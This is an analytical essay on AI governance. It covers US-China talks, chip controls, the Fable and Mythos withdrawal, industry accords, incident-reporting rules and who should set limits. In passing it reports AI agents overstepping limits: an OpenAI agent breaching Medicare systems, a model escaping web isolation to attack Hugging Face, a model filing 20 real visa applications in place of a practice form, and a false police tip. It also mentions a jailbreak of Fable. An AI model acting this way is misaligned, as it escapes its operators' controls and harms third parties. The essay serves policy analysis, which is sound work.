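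The two governments differ over what to call the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to The Korea Times, Trump objects to "artificial" because it makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese government has not adopted the new term in its own statements. In Xinhua's account of the November summit, Xi refers to AI and only Trump uses "super intelligence".

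The term "SI" has already caused confusion. When Bessent described the dialogue in a November speech, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) expanded his "SI" to "superintelligence". Readers could take this to mean that the two governments were negotiating over systems far more capable than people, but the dialogue covers AI in general, including systems already on sale. If the two countries wanted to restrict superintelligence in the narrower sense, the United States would need another name for it or a careful definition. The ambiguity is a small problem for lawyers, but it could mislead the public about how much the governments have agreed.

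### The incident channel

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was a pair of teleprinters. The 1963 agreement that created that link specified the equipment and the route of the cables. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel has no published equivalent of either agreement. On 11 November, Sputnik reported that Bessent still described the channel as something the two countries were setting up.

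The channel could prevent retaliation for an attack that neither government ordered. Suppose the OpenAI agent behind the Medicare breach had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. Chinese investigators would have traced the intrusion to American servers and might well have blamed the US government. US officials could have called promptly to explain that a company had lost control of an agent and how to block it.

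Washington can make that call only if it knows about the breach, so the channel would depend on a rule requiring companies to report such incidents quickly to their own government. Beijing would also need a reason to believe the explanation, since a state that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway agent. The company's records might show whether the explanation is true, but they could also reveal how its systems work.

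Communication in a crisis also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence ministry declined a call from the Pentagon. The two governments seem to recognise the wider problem of crisis communication. According to Xinhua, their armed forces agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on it "as soon as possible".

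Neither September text requires the advance notice of training runs that Schmidt's no-surprise rule calls for.

### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said "we didn't get into the definition". According to the article's main text, he meant the definition of "minimum", but according to the summary above it, he meant the definition of superintelligence. Neither government has published a definition of either term, so nobody can say what would breach the guardrails.

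The remark still suggests that Trump's position had shifted somewhat. Two months earlier he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was, and now he favoured some kind of guardrails. But on the same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent gave a more specific account on 20 November. In a CNBC interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he described the understanding in three ways:

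- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These rules would have different effects. Suppose a general orders an attack by a thousand drones, and each drone chooses its own targets. The first version forbids this because no person is involved in choosing the targets. Under the second, it depends on whether each strike counts as a "major" action or only the attack as a whole does. The third allows it because a person launched the operation. Both countries' armed forces are likely to prefer the third version, which would restrict them least.

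"Involved" is also a weak word, because it covers an officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds, without the time or information to question it. To fix this, the two armed forces would have to agree on how much an officer must know and how often officers should catch a bad recommendation in exercises. The same problem arises when a person approves every step of an AI system's research, and the remedy would be similar.

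The Chinese account confirms much less. In Xinhua's report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report doesn't mention guardrails or an agreement about military decisions. Xi's general principle is compatible with Bessent's claim, but China could deny having accepted any of his three versions without contradicting its own account. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

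It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. The Korea Times had expected this to be the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the remarks above are its only known results. If officials met separately, neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's reported comments to CNBC mention it. This uncertainty is a poor sign, because the date of the next meeting was one of the few commitments in the September texts that outsiders could easily check.

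### Chip controls before the summit

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also cover data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and he thought those companies were probably many years behind (AsiaOne).

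Of the measures taken around the summits, these controls come closest to limiting what a country can build, but they are American rules that China never accepted. They make Chinese AI development slower and more expensive but don't set a point at which it should stop. An H200 performs arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so a company with enough licences could still complete a very large training run. The controls also don't limit what American companies can build.

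Supporters of the controls see them as protection. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He insisted that the competition wouldn't affect the military understanding. That may be true, since both sides can keep a person involved in launching an attack without falling behind in AI development. A limit on development would be much harder to separate from the competition because it would affect who was ahead.

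The controls could also make a later limit harder to verify. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times (2026) expect further restrictions to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency, and the low demand for H200s fits that prediction. The more of its own chips China makes, the more an agreement will depend on its willingness to let inspectors into its factories.

American officials have also resisted international rules. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said after the September summit that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. An agreement between two states needn't involve global governance, so Kratsios has not ruled one out. But he would probably see an inspectorate with powers over American data centres as the "globalist scheme of control"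 he said his government rejects.

### How analysts read the record

The more hopeful analysts value the meetings because they may make contact between the two governments routine. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the Associated Press that regular contact between officials and armed forces could make stability more durable than the leaders' friendship alone would (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). After the May summit, Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had given the subject a more pragmatic framework.

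Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that some former American officials support the talks because they think Washington gains valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to Americans who think talking to China does it a favour. But Chinese officials can also read this argument, and it gives them a reason to send delegates who know little or say little. Coe and Vaynman found a similar conflict between openness and secrecy in arms inspections.

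Sceptics think the main disputes remain. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the May summit produced few major new deals, and predicted that later meetings would manage tensions and limit risks without resolving the core conflicts. The Associated Press likewise reported no major breakthroughs in September. After Shenzhen, analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) said the new chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal could test the goodwill between the two leaders.

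According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators argued that Washington had asked for the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. American officials, by contrast, tend to say that China is years behind in chips. Each side can therefore see the other's interest in talking as weakness, which gives it a reason to wait for better terms.

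Heritage's prediction has held up well so far. In the six months after the Beijing summit, the two governments created ways to discuss AI and report accidents, but neither accepted a restriction on developing it. This doesn't refute Wang, whose claim is about what regular contact might eventually make possible. After Geneva, contact stopped too soon to test that claim. The 2026 dialogue has had at least one round, but it could also end early if a dispute over Taiwan or trade intervened. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan, and Xi raised Taiwan again in Shenzhen.

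Trump and Xi are due to meet next in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with the tariff truce. They could make the September agreement more useful there by publishing a list of incidents that each side must report and a deadline for reporting them, which would not require limiting any AI system. Both governments could also release the same written version of the military understanding. If the Chinese text included even the weakest of Bessent's three versions, China would have publicly accepted a rule on the military use of AI that extends beyond nuclear weapons.

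## Who should set the limits

Presidents and their officials have negotiated every agreement on AI between the United States and China so far. AI companies, legislatures, the United Nations and groups of scientists have also tried to set limits. Whoever sets the limits should understand the technology, gain nothing from choosing bad ones, be able to make developers comply, and answer to the people affected.

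### The companies

Developers know the most about their models. They see what a new model can do before anyone else, and their safety policies contain the most detailed thresholds for dangerous abilities. They can also act without waiting for a law. Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026, about two months before Donald Trump signed an order on reviewing such models.

They also have an obvious conflict of interest. Executives may sincerely fear the technology and still find reasons to continue when stopping would cost them a fortune. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before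 the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Some AI companies have asked their rivals to slow down with them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging the industry to do so. Within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Six days later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argue that rivals break antitrust law if they agree to improve their products more slowly (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but in July senior employees of several laboratories had described "intense competitive pressure" against doing so.

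The lawsuit may fail, since replying favourably to a published essay may not amount to making an agreement. But American law lets a successful antitrust plaintiff collect three times the damages, so the companies' lawyers have good reason to worry. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories "or at least enable" them. Companies may therefore need the government's help even to set a voluntary limit together.

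On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee everyone involved. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

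The signatories already followed several of these practices (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), and the controls had sometimes failed. One OpenAI model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web, then attacked Hugging Face. The accord also lets each company decide which abilities are too dangerous, so an auditor could find every control working at a company whose limits were far too permissive. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

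Two companies have since given outside evaluators much closer access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the non-profit METR would have access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

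OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

This is a large improvement for METR, which had to justify every question in advance for its earlier report on four companies. But METR can only publish what it finds, whereas a bank examiner works for a government that can fine or close the bank. METR's access is also voluntary. If it discovered something alarming that the company considered confidential, the public might learn only that a passage was missing.

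The private verifiers Schmidt proposes could pay enough to hire people who understand the models, and could update their tests faster than most government agencies. But developers might choose the most lenient verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A public body could reduce this risk by assigning a verifier to each developer and paying it from a fee charged to all of them. Verifiers would then have less reason to please the companies they inspected, but someone would still have to decide what they should check for.

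### The Fable and Mythos dispute

In June 2026 the US government got one of the world's most capable models withdrawn within hours, ten days after Trump promised a voluntary approach. His order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones qualified. The order expressly ruled out using this process to require a licence for new models.

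An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days for review, and Politico called the cut a victory for the industry, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A 90-day review would use up half of a company's six-month lead, and a 30-day review would use up a sixth. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs a congressional group on AI, objected that the order still left companies free to release their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed in May to let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

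Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two had the same underlying abilities, but Fable had stronger safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos was available only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reported that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and, according to a source close to the company, heard no objection.

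On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that it had found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called the administration that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat.

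A formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those from allied countries, those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't immediately separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The government probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. Brown's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* quotes the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, who found this legal basis at least plausible on its face. He also said this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

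Officials said they were protecting national security. One told Axios that the government didn't regard other models as threats because none surpassed the standard set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the order would never have come if the company had fixed the flaw or paused access. Sacks said the aim was to keep people away from a "cyber weapon". The government could also cite Anthropic's own warning in April that the effects of releasing Mythos to the public "could be severe". Albergotti (2026) argued in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that if Mythos was that dangerous, Fable might be too, because users eventually find ways around every model's safeguards.

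In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the evidence, saying the technique had found only a few minor, previously known flaws, which models already on the market could find without a jailbreak. The company had spent weeks testing the safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It doubted that any developer could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and said that applying the government's standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

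Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders ask every day. The published evidence therefore favours Anthropic on whether this jailbreak was dangerous, though the government may have known more than it disclosed. The government has a better case on the wider question of who should judge safeguards, because a company that calls its own model dangerous shouldn't be the only judge of whether its safeguards are good enough.

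Brown suspected retaliation. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation. Brown also asked why flaws too dangerous for British or Japanese users were safe for American ones. Export law, which applies only to foreigners, may have been the fastest tool available. Sacks denied that the earlier quarrel had anything to do with the order. Outsiders can't tell who is right because the letter gave no details of the threat.

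In the last week of June the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide, but Mythos remained limited to approved users. Anthropic promised to let officials test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic also agreed to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon, whose complaint had started the dispute, would therefore help decide how the severity of future jailbreaks is judged.

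### A power to block releases

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to stop a release. It wants a law that lets officials block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law might require a written finding, a test the company can repeat and a deadline for a decision, and allow an appeal to a court. In June Anthropic had only a few hours to argue its case, and officials gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

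Brown doubts that Congress could write neutral rules, because any official who can block a model can also favour friends and punish critics. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order "truly outrageous" and asked how the government planned to verify every user's nationality. These are good reasons to limit the government's power to block models, but it already had that power. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called this a "de-facto licensing regime". A law could at least give a company grounds to challenge a decision in court, as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's designation.

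The voluntary framework also remained confidential. On 9 September, 28 groups ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that some details should stay secret for national security, but argues that the public and Congress need to know the standards and the procedure to hold the government accountable. The groups also feared that rules known only to the largest companies would help them keep smaller rivals out.

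### The Super Intelligence Force

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on 4 October, coordinates federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

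The Force's charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cyber risks to infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that the Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Its leaders nevertheless warned companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.

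Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is designing a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The day after the first meeting, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that the guidance separates two kinds of incident that people often confuse. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or information, while a control incident occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody asked for and that get around its operator's controls. An action that an attacker induces does not count as a control incident.

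Anthropic's visa case probably qualifies. In tests between May and August, a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications. The department processed none of them. In a separate episode in July, a model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October.

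Under the guidance, developers should also report near misses, keep logs that nobody can alter, and find the cause before restarting a system. These records would help whoever later sets a limit by showing which failures recur and which safeguards work. But as Hoefer points out, a candid report also helps anyone suing the company. American aviation law offers a way to reduce this conflict. It bars the use of the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though the underlying facts can still come out by other means.

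According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Trump told the Force both to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. These aims will conflict if a safety measure would slow American companies. The Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate body, largely because critics thought the commission put promotion first. The Force has strong security expertise and direct access to the president, but its instructions contain the same conflict.

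### What existing laws require

The European Union, California and China have legally binding rules. The table leaves out their provisions on matters such as copyright and data protection.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | China's generative AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, especially those with annual revenue above $500 million | Providers of AI services to the public in mainland China |
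| What they must do | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | Control illegal content, label AI-generated material and, if a service could influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and register |
| Strongest tools | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and orders to withdraw a model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service |
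| Main gaps | Military and national security uses, and many models that companies keep to themselves | No power to block a release | Research and models that the public can't use |

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass the EU's compute threshold in about three days. Developers who cross that threshold or California's must manage risk, but they are still allowed to build larger models. China exercises more control than either before a product reaches the public, but many of the tests it requires concern political content and discrimination, not autonomous invention.

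The EU comes closest to having a regulator that could enforce a limit on the models themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers, and it can restrict or recall a model that poses a serious risk across the EU. Its staff are independent of the American companies, but it gets much of its information from them. A developer could also respond to a limit by keeping its strongest system out of Europe and using it for research at home.

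California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell the state about their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, which matters if the strongest systems never go on sale. But the law defines a critical incident narrowly. A loss of control normally counts only if it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified. The law separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

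The fines also differ. California's maximum for one violation is about $1 million, a millionth of Anthropic's roughly $1 trillion valuation in July. A fine of three per cent of turnover would cost a large developer hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The future of state rules was uncertain, because Brown reported in June that Congress and the White House were negotiating a package that would override some state AI laws.

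National governments have power that companies lack, and the better ones also have elections, courts and a free press. But each answers mainly to its own people. An American regulator may be fair to Americans and still allow a system that puts people in other countries at risk, because they can't vote in American elections.

### Two powers deciding for everyone

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China would lead reviews of attacks on illegal AI projects, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve medium-sized training runs. Under Plan A, the same two governments would raise the ceiling together, with other countries as observers.

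These two states have the leading developers, and no limit will work if either ignores it. A council of two can also decide quickly when its members agree. The Soviet Union and the United States negotiated their main nuclear treaties without waiting for other countries.

But the two countries have about 1.75 billion of the world's more than 8.2 billion people. Nearly four fifths of humanity would have no government in the negotiations, and Chinese citizens can't vote theirs out. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. Observers could learn that the two powers were about to take that risk, but couldn't stop them. They could also find that the two had agreed on rules protecting their own companies from competitors elsewhere.

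The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other parties gave up the right to acquire them. In return, the treaty promised those other states access to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to pursuing disarmament. Many of them think the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain. A two-power AI agreement would face the same complaint if the two powers asked other states to forgo open-weight models and offered them only observer status in return.

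The other states also have some power. An agreement based on counting chips needs inspectors at ASML in the Netherlands and at factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Those three governments could demand a vote in return for access. Taiwan's participation would be especially awkward because Beijing does not accept that Taiwan has a government entitled to sign a treaty.

One compromise is to make it harder to raise a limit than to lower it. Raising a limit could require the approval of both the United States and China, plus most of the other members. Either power could pause development alone, since a pause imposes less risk on everyone else. This would give other countries a say in the decisions that matter most to them, but it would slow increases that Plan A relies on to stay ahead of secret projects.

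### All states

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy. Governments discuss AI policy at the Dialogue, which plans to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body covers military AI.

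When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote gives the panel a broader mandate than any other body that studies AI, but it shows how little the UN can do when the leading AI power objects. The panel can't force companies to give it information, and they hold most of the important evidence.

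China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, probably to be based in Shanghai, and Xi Jinping repeated the proposal to Pacific leaders that November. Chinese officials say it would help poorer countries share in AI's benefits and encourage common rules and standards. Many governments want such help, and the American-led groups have offered them little. But an organization with its headquarters and much of its funding in China would have trouble persuading Washington that it was a neutral inspector. Its published aims also focus on cooperation rather than on restricting China's own developers.

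The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow a universal process can be. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in 2013 to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without a person's decision, but they didn't agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write the text, and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

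The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. If a compute limit had also taken 13 years to negotiate, and algorithms had become three times as efficient every year, developers could have stayed within the limit first proposed and still gained the equivalent of about 1.6 million times as much computation by the end. Although consensus protects every state from rules it dislikes, it leaves all of them exposed to a dangerous project in a state that refuses to agree.

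Global agreements can move faster under other rules. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer in 1987, two years after their first general treaty on the subject. Panels of experts regularly report on the science and on possible substitutes for the banned chemicals. Members can then vote to speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covers. The change needs a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and developed countries, and it binds all members without another round of ratification. In practice members have usually agreed by consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one state to hold out.

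AI is harder to limit than ozone-destroying chemicals were. Companies had useful substitutes for most of those chemicals, and the chemicals gave no state a military advantage. Outsiders could also measure them in the air, but a secret training run would leave no such trace. In 2018, for example, scientists reported that someone was producing a banned chemical again, and they later traced much of it to eastern China.

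### Scientists and the public

Scientists can propose limits that are better informed than a diplomat's and less self-serving than a company's. Members of the International Dialogues on AI Safety drew up their red lines together even while their governments distrusted each other. But many leading researchers work for AI companies, own shares in them or hope to. Even researchers with no such ties have no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. Estimating whether a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster is a technical problem, though it may be a hard one, but the people who would live with the result should decide whether to accept that chance in return for faster cures.

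Climate policy separates these two jobs fairly well. Scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change write the assessments. Governments approve the summary line by line, then decide what to do in separate negotiations. They have sometimes weakened the summaries, but they can't easily claim later that they weren't warned of the danger.

Polls provide some evidence about what the public would accept. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (Gallup, 2025) found that 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup did the work with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Schmidt. The result supports having rules but doesn't identify an acceptable limit, and Americans can't consent on behalf of Kenyans or Brazilians. Testing whether superintelligence meets the Future of Life Institute's condition of "strong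 public buy-in" would require asking people in many countries a much more specific question.

A citizens' assembly is better suited to difficult trade-offs. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population, and the members hear from experts on several sides before making recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens and a chairwoman considered the country's ban on abortion. It recommended liberalising the law, and in 2018 two thirds of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. The assembly helped politicians face a question they had avoided, while leaving the decision to voters.

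A worldwide assembly on AI could ask what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for particular benefits. If 100 members reflected the world's population, about 17 would be Chinese and four American, so most would come from countries left out of a two-power council. Chinese members might not be free to criticise their government, and the organisers would have great influence through their choice of experts and questions. An assembly could advise on acceptable risk and publish its reasons, but it would be poorly placed to rule on a technical dispute or to stop a training run within hours.

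### Dividing the work

Since each candidate has a different weakness, an agreement could have different bodies propose the limits, decide on them and inspect for compliance. Nuclear inspection already works roughly this way, with technical findings kept separate from political decisions about how to respond. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect facilities, its board of 35 states judges whether a country has complied, and the UN Security Council can impose penalties.

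For AI, a scientific panel could propose where to set the limit and estimate the risk on each side of it. Companies would have to give the panel their test results and answer its questions, but would have no vote. The panel could include experts from the United States, China and other countries, and would publish its disagreements instead of hiding them in a compromise. A citizens' assembly could advise the panel on how to weigh the risk of disasters against the delay of benefits.

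Governments would make the decision. The United States and China would need vetoes, because neither will accept a limit it cannot refuse. Under the rule proposed above, however, they would need wider support to raise the limit. National laws would make the decision binding on companies, with penalties large enough to matter to a trillion-dollar firm. This would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying a public rule instead of making a private agreement.

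A separate inspectorate would check compliance. It could use private verifiers for much of the technical work, as Schmidt suggested, as long as the companies under inspection did not choose them. Both powers would supply inspectors, who could not own shares in the developers or be responsible for winning an AI race. The inspectors would report factual findings to the governments and publish as much as security allowed.

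Some dangers require action before governments can vote. The inspectorate could therefore have the power to suspend a model briefly, perhaps for 14 days, if it gave the developer written reasons and a way to repeat the test. Any longer suspension would need governments' confirmation. Under this procedure, Amazon could still have reported its jailbreak on 11 June, and inspectors could still have acted the next day. But Anthropic would have known what it was supposed to fix, and specialists with no stake in the dispute would have examined the claim. The actual restrictions on Fable lasted 18 days.

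Dividing the work has drawbacks. A company could send evidence to one body and withhold it from another, and each body could blame the others for a failure. More people would also see secrets. The agreement would need to require whoever receives a warning to pass it on. It would also need to set a deadline for each decision and keep the existing limit in force if the deadline passed without one.

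Governments could also weaken inspections by controlling who carries them out. The International Atomic Energy Agency lets a country reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude about a third of the most experienced inspectors assigned to it. The United States and China would surely want the same right, since any inspector might be a spy. An AI agreement could limit each to a fixed number of refusals a year and let inspections continue with the remaining staff until replacements arrived.
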